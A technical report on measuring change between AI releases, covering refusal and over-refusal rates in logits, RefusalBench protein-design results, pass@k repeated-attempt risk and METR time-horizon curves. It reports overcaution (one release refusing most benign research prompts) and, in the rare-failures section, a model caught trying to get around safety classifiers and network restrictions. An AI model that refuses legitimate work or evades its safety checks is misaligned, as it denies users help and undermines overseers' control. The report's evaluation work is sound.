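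In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a score of 96.34 percent for that model and 97.46 percent for a retest of Opus 4.8, both far below the older figures. Only a comparison within one card uses the same prompts for both models, and the grading should also be the same. Comparing Opus 5 with the original figure for Opus 4.6 instead would suggest a tenfold rise in harmful answers in five months. The next table makes the comparison within the card, both through the programming interface (API) without a system prompt and on the consumer site Claude.ai with one. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

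| Setting | Release | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts refused | Separation | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | Opus 4.8 | 97.46% (±0.13) | 0.35% (±0.04) | 9.30 | −1.00 |
| API | Opus 5 | 96.34% (±0.16) | 0.09% (±0.02) | 10.28 | −1.87 |
| Claude.ai | Opus 4.8 | 98.79% (±0.09) | 0.55% (±0.06) | 9.60 | −0.40 |
| Claude.ai | Opus 5 | 98.54% (±0.14) | 0.47% (±0.08) | 9.57 | −0.57 |

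How much better Opus 5 is at separating the two kinds of prompt depends on the product. Through the API, it improves by 0.98 logits (±0.26) and is also less ready to refuse. On Claude.ai, the change in separation is close to zero, at −0.03 logits (±0.24).

The card has results in both settings for four models. The system prompt made all four more ready to refuse, by 0.6 to 2.3 logits, while separation rose for two and fell for two (own calculations). Gupta and Tanwisuth found the same pattern in their experiment. The settings also differ in their use of extended reasoning, though. The API figures for Opus 5 mix runs with and without it, while on Claude.ai the model always reasons first.

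A higher rate of safe responses to harmful requests can come from better judgment or from more caution, so it has to be read together with the refusal rate on benign requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports that safe responses to harmful requests rose from 97.27 percent for Opus 4 to 98.76 percent for Opus 4.1, a gain of 0.80 logits (own calculation). The card reports refusal rates on benign requests separately. For coding requests about cybersecurity, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more benign ones, so at least part of the change is a greater readiness to refuse.

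### Borderline requests as difficulty levels

Harmless requests range from baking questions to a medical student's question about nerve-agent symptoms. Treating plainly harmless and borderline requests as separate difficulty levels shows whether a release improved on both.

Anthropic tried this by adding elaborate justifications and academic framing to harmless prompts to make them harder. Sonnet 4.5's over-refusal rate rose from 0.09 percent on the standard set to 8.50 percent on the harder set, while Opus 4.6's fell from 0.68 to 0.04 percent. The equal-slope assumption fails badly here because the harder set was easier for Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the difference to Sonnet 4.5 tending to treat a detailed backstory as a sign of deception, while Opus 4.6 responds to the underlying question. The company suggests that Opus 4.6 did better on the harder set because that set is in English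 and has no explosives category. Language can explain only part of the improvement, because Opus 4.6's over-refusal rate on the standard set's English prompts was 0.37 percent, about nine times its rate on the harder set.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses more carefully built levels, with 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in a set ask for the same kind of task but name different target proteins: a human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), and one from a toxin or an organism under special US controls (dual-use). Nineteen models attempted each prompt five times under the same short system prompt, and panels of models from other companies graded the answers. Three of the nineteen were successive releases of Claude Opus. Each cell below covers about 235 attempts, and the logits in brackets are this report's calculations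 from the counts that the percentages imply.

| Prompts | Opus 4.5 refused | Opus 4.6 refused | Opus 4.7 refused | Change from 4.6 to 4.7, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% (−0.71) | 33.3% (−0.69) | 76.6% (1.19) | 1.88 |
| Borderline | 91.9% (2.43) | 91.5% (2.37) | 96.2% (3.22) | 0.85 |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% | not measurable |

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but Opus 4.7 refused much more often. On the same prompts, there were 112 attempts where only Opus 4.7 refused and one where only Opus 4.6 did.

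Weidener and colleagues conclude that the tightening made discrimination worse, because Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones, fell from 0.67 to 0.23. But a greater readiness to refuse both kinds of prompt could have caused this fall by itself. Suppose Opus 4.6 would really refuse 99.7 percent of dual-use prompts, which is compatible with no failures to refuse in 235 attempts. If the logit of that rate then rose by 1.88, as it did on benign prompts, the rate would reach 99.95 percent. The logit gap between the two kinds of prompt would be unchanged, yet J would still drop from 0.66 to 0.23. The practical complaint still holds, because users lost legitimate help and there was almost no harmful compliance left to prevent.

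The gap between the borderline and benign logits shrank from 3.07 to 2.04, but this apparent loss of separation is too uncertain to rely on. The standard error of 0.46 on the 1.03 drop (own calculation) assumes independent attempts, and the attempts were far from independent. Anthropic's models refused practically every borderline prompt except the five asking for data-analysis scripts, so the borderline logit in effect describes only those five.

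Even the dual-use prompts on this test describe legitimate research, so refusing all of them is not clearly correct. All three Opus releases refused every time on 15 separate prompts written to deserve refusal. The change between releases may not lie in the model itself. Of the 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8 percent cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a filter that works from a few fixed templates. Their study compares the services Anthropic sold under three names, which may include such a filter as well as a model.

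Anthropic's system cards report an over-refusal rate of 0.7 percent for Opus 4.6, while *RefusalBench* reports 33 percent, a difference of 4.3 logits (own calculation). Refusal rates depend on the prompts as well as the model, so a new release can refuse more often than the previous one on protein design but less often on everyday sensitive topics.

### Regression on release

All of these comparisons could come from one logistic regression on individual responses:

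logit(refusal) = readiness of the release + (separation of the release × h) + prompt effect

Here h is ½ for harmful prompts and −½ for harmless ones. The regression estimates readiness and separation for each release, with standard errors, and the prompt effect accounts for prompts that all models refuse more often. For borderline levels, the analyst replaces the separation term with an effect for each combination of release and level.

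There appears to be no published study that models refusals across successive releases in this way. The regressions that do exist answer neighbouring questions:

- Weidener and colleagues used one to compare providers. Anthropic's models had 21 times the odds of refusing that other companies' models had, after adjustment for task and risk level. For the three Opus releases, they used paired tests instead.
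- *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) modelled false refusals by model, task, wording and the persona named in the prompt. The choice of model mattered most.
- *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) fitted separate regressions for Claude and ChatGPT. Its predictors describe the relationship and the behaviour that appear in each prompt.

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, two Qwen models have coefficients of −19.34 relative to an older Llama model. Taken literally, that divides the odds of refusal by about 250 million (own calculation). Most likely these models hardly ever refused, and the estimates moved towards minus infinity until the regression's penalty stopped them. A regression on releases would face the same difficulty, so cells with no refusals need as much care here as in other comparisons.

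The other difficulty is the small number of models. The 95 percent interval for Weidener and colleagues' odds ratio ran from 14.6 to 30.3 when they allowed for similarity among responses to the same prompt, but from 5.7 to 77.6 when they allowed for similarity among responses from the same model. Thousands of responses can't make up for having only four Anthropic models, and there would be even less evidence for a trend across three releases.

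### Rare failures: rates and counts

Halving a failure rate from 2 to 1 percent lowers its logit by 0.70, and halving it from 0.02 to 0.01 percent lowers it by almost the same amount, 0.69. But in a million attempts, the first improvement prevents 10,000 failures and the second prevents 100.

Medical researchers distinguish relative risk, a ratio of two rates, from absolute risk, the rates themselves and the difference between them. For rare failures, a logit difference measures relative risk, so it doesn't show how many people a change affects. Evaluators should therefore report the rates next to the logits, along with the expected number of failures:

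expected failures = failure rate × number of attempts

The number of failures depends on the number of attempts as well as the failure rate, and both change between releases. If a new release has half the failure rate but receives three times as many requests, the number of failures rises by 50%.

Logits and error counts give different pictures of the change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Through the API, over-refusal fell by 1.36 logits and harmful answers rose by 0.38, so the improvement looks more than three times as large as the deterioration. But per 1,000 prompts of each kind, Opus 5 refused 2.6 fewer harmless requests and gave 11.2 more harmful answers. Total errors in those 2,000 prompts rose from about 29 to 37 or 38, even though separation increased by about one logit. The total would fall only if harmless requests outnumbered harmful ones by more than about four to one (own calculations).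 They almost certainly do in ordinary use, but a harmful answer can also matter far more than a needless refusal. Anthropic describes many of the harmful answers as giving too much practical detail on illegal drugs or disordered eating.

Reporting counts alongside rates matters most when the rates are very low. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Opus 5 trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. A rate of 0.01 percent has a logit of −9.2, but at 10 million completions a day it would mean 1,000 such attempts daily.

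### Failure over repeated attempts

A user who gets a refusal can try again. If every attempt fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model fails on 1 percent of attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6 percent in 10 independent attempts and 63 percent in 100. As long as this chance is small, it is roughly k × p for k attempts with failure rate p, so its logit is about ln k higher than the logit of p, and the logit gap between two releases stays about the same.

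The formula holds for one prompt, so *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) applies it to each prompt separately and then averages the results. The order matters because some prompts produce failures more readily than others. Once a vulnerable prompt has produced a failure, further attempts don't change its result, but a robust prompt may take thousands of attempts to produce one.

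To describe the variation, they assume that the prompts' failure rates follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, whose average is α/(α + β). The probability of s failures in b attempts at a randomly chosen prompt is then

(ways to choose s of b attempts) × B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. The analyst finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, and averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. The next table shows how much the variation matters when the average rate is 1 percent. The last column uses α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, so most prompts almost never fail and a few fail often.

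| Attempts per prompt | Prompts with at least one failure, if all are alike | Prompts with at least one failure, if they vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% |

In both columns, a small failure rate grows large with repeated attempts, but assuming that every prompt has the same failure rate greatly exaggerates how fast it grows. Repeated attempts can also reverse which release is safer. For example, one release might fail 1 percent of the time on every prompt, while another always fails on 2 percent of prompts and never on the rest. On single attempts, the first is 0.70 logits safer. After 100 attempts per prompt, the first has failed at least once on 63 percent of prompts and the second still on only 2 percent, so the second is 4.4 logits safer.

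Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on harmful requests from AdvBench and on mathematics and programming problems, using 10,000 recorded attempts per prompt as the reference. From a much smaller sample, the method predicted the failure and success rates over many attempts far better than extending a straight line on logarithmic axes, which had been the usual approach. They also recommend using most attempts on the prompts with the fewest failures so far, because the rate after thousands of attempts depends mainly on how many prompts have very low rates, and small samples provide the least information about those prompts.

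The formula can understate the risk in safety tests because it applies to someone who resends the same prompt. A determined attacker rewords the request after each refusal, and each rewording may raise the chance of a harmful answer.

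## Would another transform serve better?

No transform has clearly beaten the logit on AI results, but ln(−ln p) fits about as well and gives very different predictions for very easy and very hard tasks. Most of the evidence comes from METR's software tasks. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it, so the difficulty scale doesn't depend on the AI results, and researchers can check which transform turns those results into straight, parallel lines.

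### What each transform assumes

The logit gives parallel lines when the luck in an attempt follows a logistic distribution. Other distributions lead to other link functions, which relate the success rate to ability minus difficulty. The table lists four transforms and, for each, what a better release must do to gain equally at every difficulty level.

| Transform | Formula | Meaning of an equal gain at every level |
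|---|---|---|
| Logit | ln(p/(1 − p)) | The odds of success grow by the same factor |
| Probit | z(p) | The success rate moves the same distance along a normal curve |
| Log failure rate | ln(1 − p) | The failure rate shrinks by the same factor |
| Log of −log p | ln(−ln p) | The success rate changes from p to p^c, with the same c |

The probit suits attempts in which luck is the sum of many small, independent influences, because such sums are approximately normal.

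The log failure rate suits releases that add safeguards. If a new release checks its work and catches half of its errors on any task, its failure rate halves at every difficulty level, which is the same shift on the log scale each time. This pattern can't hold for all failure rates, because if a release fails on 80 percent of hard tasks, its predecessor can't have failed twice as often.

The last transform suits tasks with many steps that must all succeed. If a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability q, then p = q^n, and

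ln(−ln p) = ln n + ln(−ln q)

The first term depends only on the task and the second only on the model, so the models' lines are parallel. Higher values mean more failures.

Suppose a newer release raises the success rate on medium tasks from 50 to 70 percent. If lines are parallel on one of these scales, that gain also determines the newer release's results on all other tasks:

| Older release | Newer release, logit | Probit | Log failure rate | ln(−ln p) |
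|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 95.5% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 20.6% | 22.4% | 46.0% | 30.6% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 40.6% | 9.4% |

Easy tasks barely distinguish the transforms. When failures are rare, the logit and ln(−ln p) are both close to the log failure rate, apart from the sign. Hard tasks distinguish them much better. An evaluator who knew everything else exactly would need about 140 attempts by the newer release on the 10 percent tasks to distinguish the logit from ln(−ln p) with 80 percent power, compared with about 6,600 on the 90 percent tasks. Distinguishing the logit from the probit would take about 3,800 attempts on the 10 percent tasks or 1,200 on the 1 percent tasks. But lucky guesses and unsolvable items also distort results most on hard tasks, so they can easily look like evidence for a different transform.

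### METR's logistic fit

For a model with a 50 percent time horizon of h minutes and a task that takes a person t minutes, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the logistic curve as

logit(p) = β(ln h − ln t)

The difficulty slope β is the number of logits a model loses for each unit of ln t, so doubling the length of a task costs 0.69β logits. Setting p to 80 percent gives the 80 percent horizon:

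h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With a slope of 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that it was between a sixth and a quarter, which corresponds to slopes of about 0.8 to 1 (own calculation).

The researcher Jacob Hilton ran METR's code and published the slopes in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. The last column of the table is this report's own calculation.

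| Test-taker | Slope β | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1.13 | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.01 | 25% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.95 | 23% |
| davinci-002 (GPT-3) | 0.94 | 23% |
| GPT-4 0125 | 0.92 | 22% |
| o1-preview | 0.88 | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 18% |
| GPT-4 0314 | 0.81 | 18% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.80 | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 0.80 | 18% |
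| GPT-4 1106 | 0.78 | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 0.76 | 16% |
| o1 | 0.74 | 15% |
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Humans | 0.56 | 8% |

The slopes show no steady trend from older to newer models. If the slopes were exact, o1's success rate would fall by 3.0 logits between a four-minute task and a four-hour one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's would fall by 4.1 (own calculation).

The choice of tasks also affects the slopes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) estimated slopes of 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5 on the first version of METR's data, where 15 of 32 models had slopes above 1. On the second version, which has more tasks, only one of 20 models did.

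### One slope or many?

METR's 2026 note began with a mistake in the fitting procedure, which until March 2026 penalised large values of β and so made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The slopes in Hilton's table predate the correction, so they are probably a little too low.

METR then compared the logistic curve with alternatives including a Weibull curve, a very thick-tailed curve, several flexible curves, and a logistic curve with one slope for all models. It repeatedly left out a family of similar tasks, fitted each curve to the remaining results, and predicted the missing ones. The shared-slope logistic curve had the lowest error on both measures, so giving each model its own slope evidently adds more noise than information. This result supports the equal-slope assumption for software tasks ordered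 by how long they take humans, although the models' slopes could still differ slightly.

Sharing the slope matters most for the strongest model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.6. Its 50 percent horizon is 12 hours with its own slope and a little over 8 hours with the shared one (own calculation). The longest task in the set takes less than 30 hours, so few results constrain the curve for long tasks, and a few failures on very short tasks can make it shallower. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, although the altered results were strictly better. The curve became steeper, and the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

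This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks. If a model fails 10 percent of the tasks on which the curve predicts a 0.1 percent failure rate, the whole fitted curve becomes shallower. One of METR's remedies multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, which keeps the predicted failure rate at or above 0.5 percent. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raise the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent.

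Errors in the task lengths flatten the curve too. METR estimates that 80 percent of timed attempts by people fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When a task has no usable timing, a researcher estimates its length, and 80 percent of those estimates fall within a factor of four. A rough correction for this noise brings the curves closer together. The 50 percent horizon for Opus 4.6 becomes 7.6 hours with the ordinary logistic curve, 7.9 with the shared slope and 6.8 with the Weibull. METR warns that the size of the correction is very uncertain. It also considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, because a different sample of tasks could often halve or double a horizon.

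### A constant chance of failure per minute

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler explanation for why success falls with task length. Suppose a model has the same chance of a fatal error in each minute of work, measured in human time. This chance is called the hazard rate. The success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50 percent horizon h as its half-life:

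p = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a model with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. The 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5), and the 99 percent horizon is about one seventieth of it.

Taking the logarithm of −ln p gives

ln(−ln p) = ln t − ln h + ln(ln 2)

so all models trace parallel lines with a slope of 1 on the ln(−ln p) scale, and a release that halves the hazard moves its line down by 0.69.

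Ord drew the curve over METR's results for six AI models and judged that it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. Humans did better on long tasks than the theory predicts. They succeeded half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies 6 percent at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 percent. This may be because people recover from mistakes better than AI models do, or because the human results combine people of different ability.

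### The hardest subtask

Hilton starts from the idea that a longer task is more likely to contain an especially hard part. In his account, a task draws one random number for each unit of its length, and a model draws a number of its own for each unit of its strength. The model succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. If the model draws m numbers and the task draws n, each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so

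p = m/(m + n)

The odds of success are m/n, as in the Bradley–Terry model of contests, which also underlies chess ratings and has the same form as Rasch's formula for test items. If n is proportional to human time, the logit is ln h − ln t, and every model's slope should be 1. Hilton points out that most of the measured slopes are a little below 1, as they would be if human time were a noisy measure of n.

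The next table shows what each theory predicts when a model's 50 percent horizon doubles from 60 to 120 minutes.

| Task length | Constant hazard: success rates | Gain in logits | Fall in ln(−ln p) | Bradley–Terry: success rates | Gain in logits | Fall in ln(−ln p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% to 92% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 80% to 89% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 60 minutes | 50% to 71% | 0.88 | 0.69 | 50% to 67% | 0.69 | 0.54 |
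| 240 minutes | 6% to 25% | 1.61 | 0.69 | 20% to 33% | 0.69 | 0.38 |

Parallel lines on one scale are therefore not parallel on the other. If the hazard is constant, an evaluator who uses logits finds an interaction of 0.87 between the 15-minute and 240-minute tasks. The new release would seem to have improved mainly on long tasks, although its hazard had halved on all tasks. If Hilton's account is right, using ln(−ln p) makes equal progress look faster on short tasks.

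Hilton notes that the constant hazard theory leaves out recovery from small errors, and that his own leaves out failures on parts of a task that are easier than the hardest one. In a reply, Ord suggested modeling a task as a series of subtasks with varying success rates, all of which a model must pass. He called the constant hazard a first approximation and expected a better theory to replace it.

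### Which curve fits better?

A constant hazard implies a slope of −ln p/(1 − p) on the logit scale, which is 1.39 at a success rate of 50 percent, 2.96 at 6 percent and never less than 1. Twelve of the 14 AI slopes in Hilton's table are below 1, which counts against a single constant hazard for all tasks. However, noisy task lengths and METR's old penalty both lowered the estimates.

Hamilton (2026) tested the theory more formally with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change as a task goes on:

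p = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The parameter s sets the time scale. Rearranging the formula gives ln(−ln p) = κ(ln t − ln s), a straight line in ln t with slope κ. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls during a task if κ is less than 1. Hamilton estimated κ to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for humans.

Ord then withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The models' κ values also clustered around 0.6 and changed little as models improved, so their lines are roughly parallel on the ln(−ln p) scale too.

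In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull and logistic curves each fitted seven models better than the other did, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. METR's cross-validation also gave similar errors for the Weibull and the ordinary logistic curve. But METR tried a shared slope only with the logistic curve. Fitting a shared-slope Weibull too would have shown directly whether models' lines are closer to parallel in logits or in ln(−ln p).

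The two curves almost coincide between success rates of 20 and 80 percent but diverge at the extremes. According to Ord, the 99 percent horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve than on the logistic one. He slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible theory but concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, compared with METR's 228.

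### What repeated runs reveal

κ can be below 1 even if the hazard is constant within every task, provided some tasks are riskier per minute than others. As tasks get longer, success on the risky ones becomes rare, and most of the remaining successes come from the safer ones. The average success rate then falls more slowly than it would if all tasks were alike. Ord mentioned this in a footnote to his first paper, and Zhao proved that such a mixture can produce any METR-style logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less. Pooled success rates therefore can't show whether the hazard changes within a task.

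Repeated runs of the same task offer a better test. With a constant hazard, two successful runs of a 30-minute task are as likely as one successful run of a 60-minute task. This also holds for the average over many tasks, provided the mix of risky and safe tasks is the same at both lengths. Zhao compared the curve for two successes with the curve for one. The curves should be a factor of two apart in task length if the hazard is constant, at least that far apart if it falls, and at most that far apart if it rises.

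No model's 95 percent interval lay entirely above one doubling, so the test gave no evidence of a falling hazard. When the test used runs started at different times, the interval lay entirely below one doubling for all five leading models in METR's first dataset and for three of five in the second. This suggests a rising hazard, but the evidence is fragile. When Zhao used all pairs of runs in the second dataset, the result held for nine of ten leading models, but it held for none of the ten when he included only tasks that people had actually been timed on. The test also assumes that runs are independent and that pooled results follow a logistic curve. Even if the result is correct, it might arise because errors accumulate during a task, or because difficulty for AI models grows faster than human time.

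Differences between tasks also affect high-reliability horizons. Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives each task its own random difficulty in addition to its length. Zhao reports that the curve for a typical task then differs from the average curve, and that the 80 percent horizon changes by about a factor of ten.

An experiment can avoid much of this problem by changing the length of a task while keeping its content the same. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) recorded 10,664 attempts at tasks of varying length. Geometric decay, in which every step has the same chance of ending the attempt, fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task type. In the others, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped. The study compared geometric decay only with a threshold and a straight line, so it doesn't show that geometric decay fits better than the logistic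 curve. But success decayed at different rates on different types of task, and variation of this kind would flatten METR's pooled curves.

### Uneven steps in human time

A plot of logits against the logarithm of human time can also bend because the time axis is wrong, even if the logit is the right transform. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted 26 AI models' results on METR's 228 tasks with

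logit(p) = a − β f(log₂ t)

Here a is the model's ability, and f is a flexible curve that converts human time to difficulty. All models share the same f and β, so their lines can bend but must stay parallel. This version predicted held-out results better than METR's shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. The shared-slope curve did better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of the 12.

The fitted difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the curve is nearly flat and a straight line does not follow it.

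Nguyen and Fithian also plotted success at seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, on a logit scale against release date. The lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks nearly merge, so the time a task takes humans is little help in predicting which of those tasks a model will solve. We can't use the plot to test whether progress is equal at all lengths, because it shows fitted values from statistical models that assume a shared slope.

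In the same study, the models' estimated abilities, once rescaled, almost matched METR's published horizons on a logarithmic axis. The study's own time horizons, which allow for the flat stretch, matched METR's less closely. METR's chart may therefore track ability in logits more closely than it tracks the length of tasks that models can complete.

### Is an equal gain in logits equal progress?

Whether progress looks steady or explosive depends on the unit. A horizon that doubles from 6 to 12 hours grows by as many hours as in all earlier progress combined, but on the logistic curve that doubling covers the same number of logits as one from 1 to 2 minutes.

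Critics of AI capability scales argue that the choice of curve determines the size of each step. The Epoch Capabilities Index also uses a logistic curve. If a benchmark has a slope of 1, a rise from 27 to 50 percent counts as one unit of ability and a rise from 50 to 88 percent counts as two, only because of the curve's shape. Another curve could fit the scores about equally well and give different step sizes.

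More data would not settle which distances between abilities are right, because different scales can predict the same success rates. Suppose three releases have abilities of 0, 1 and 2 logits. Replacing each ability and difficulty x with e^x changes the abilities to 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the success rate becomes ability/(ability + difficulty). The predicted success rates stay the same, but the two steps between releases are no longer equal, and the second is now 2.7 times as large as the first. Ord prefers this multiplicative version in his reply to Hilton and notes that linear progress in chess ratings is exponential progress in the underlying strength.

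Only the logit version meets Rasch's requirement that ability and difficulty combine by subtraction. Equal steps on its scale are equal changes in the log-odds of passing test items, but not necessarily equal changes in what the items are supposed to measure, since doing well on mathematics questions isn't the same as being good at mathematics.

The critics concede that almost any reasonable curve gives a similar order of models and a similar upward trend. Even models' simple ranks correlate at about 0.97 with their values on the Epoch index. The assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape matters more. If the shape changed gradually from older, easier benchmarks to newer, harder ones, steady progress could look like acceleration.

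Replies to the critics differ on how much this matters. One says the people who build these measures already accept the argument. Another compares ability to temperature, since different thermometers also give different readings between their fixed points. It recommends judging a scale by how well it predicts outcomes people care about. A third argues that a straight line on the Epoch index and an exponential rise in time horizons are the same progress in different units. That would remove the apparent conflict between the charts, but it wouldn't show which one measures progress in equal steps.

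The objection doesn't affect statements about odds. If a release's odds of success on a set of items rise from 1 to 3, they have tripled, whichever curve an evaluator prefers. If they triple on both easy and hard items, it is reasonable to predict that they will also triple on items in between. Neither statement implies that the model has become three times as capable, or that an equal gain in logits elsewhere would be equally useful or equally hard to achieve.

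Claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down depend much more on the scale. Suppose the hazard is constant and the horizon doubles with each release, from 60 to 120, 240 and 480 minutes. Success on four-hour tasks then rises from 6 to 25, 50 and 71 percent. On the logit scale, the gains are 1.61, 1.10 and 0.88, so progress seems to slow down. On the ln(−ln p) scale, the value changes by 0.69 with each release, so progress seems steady.
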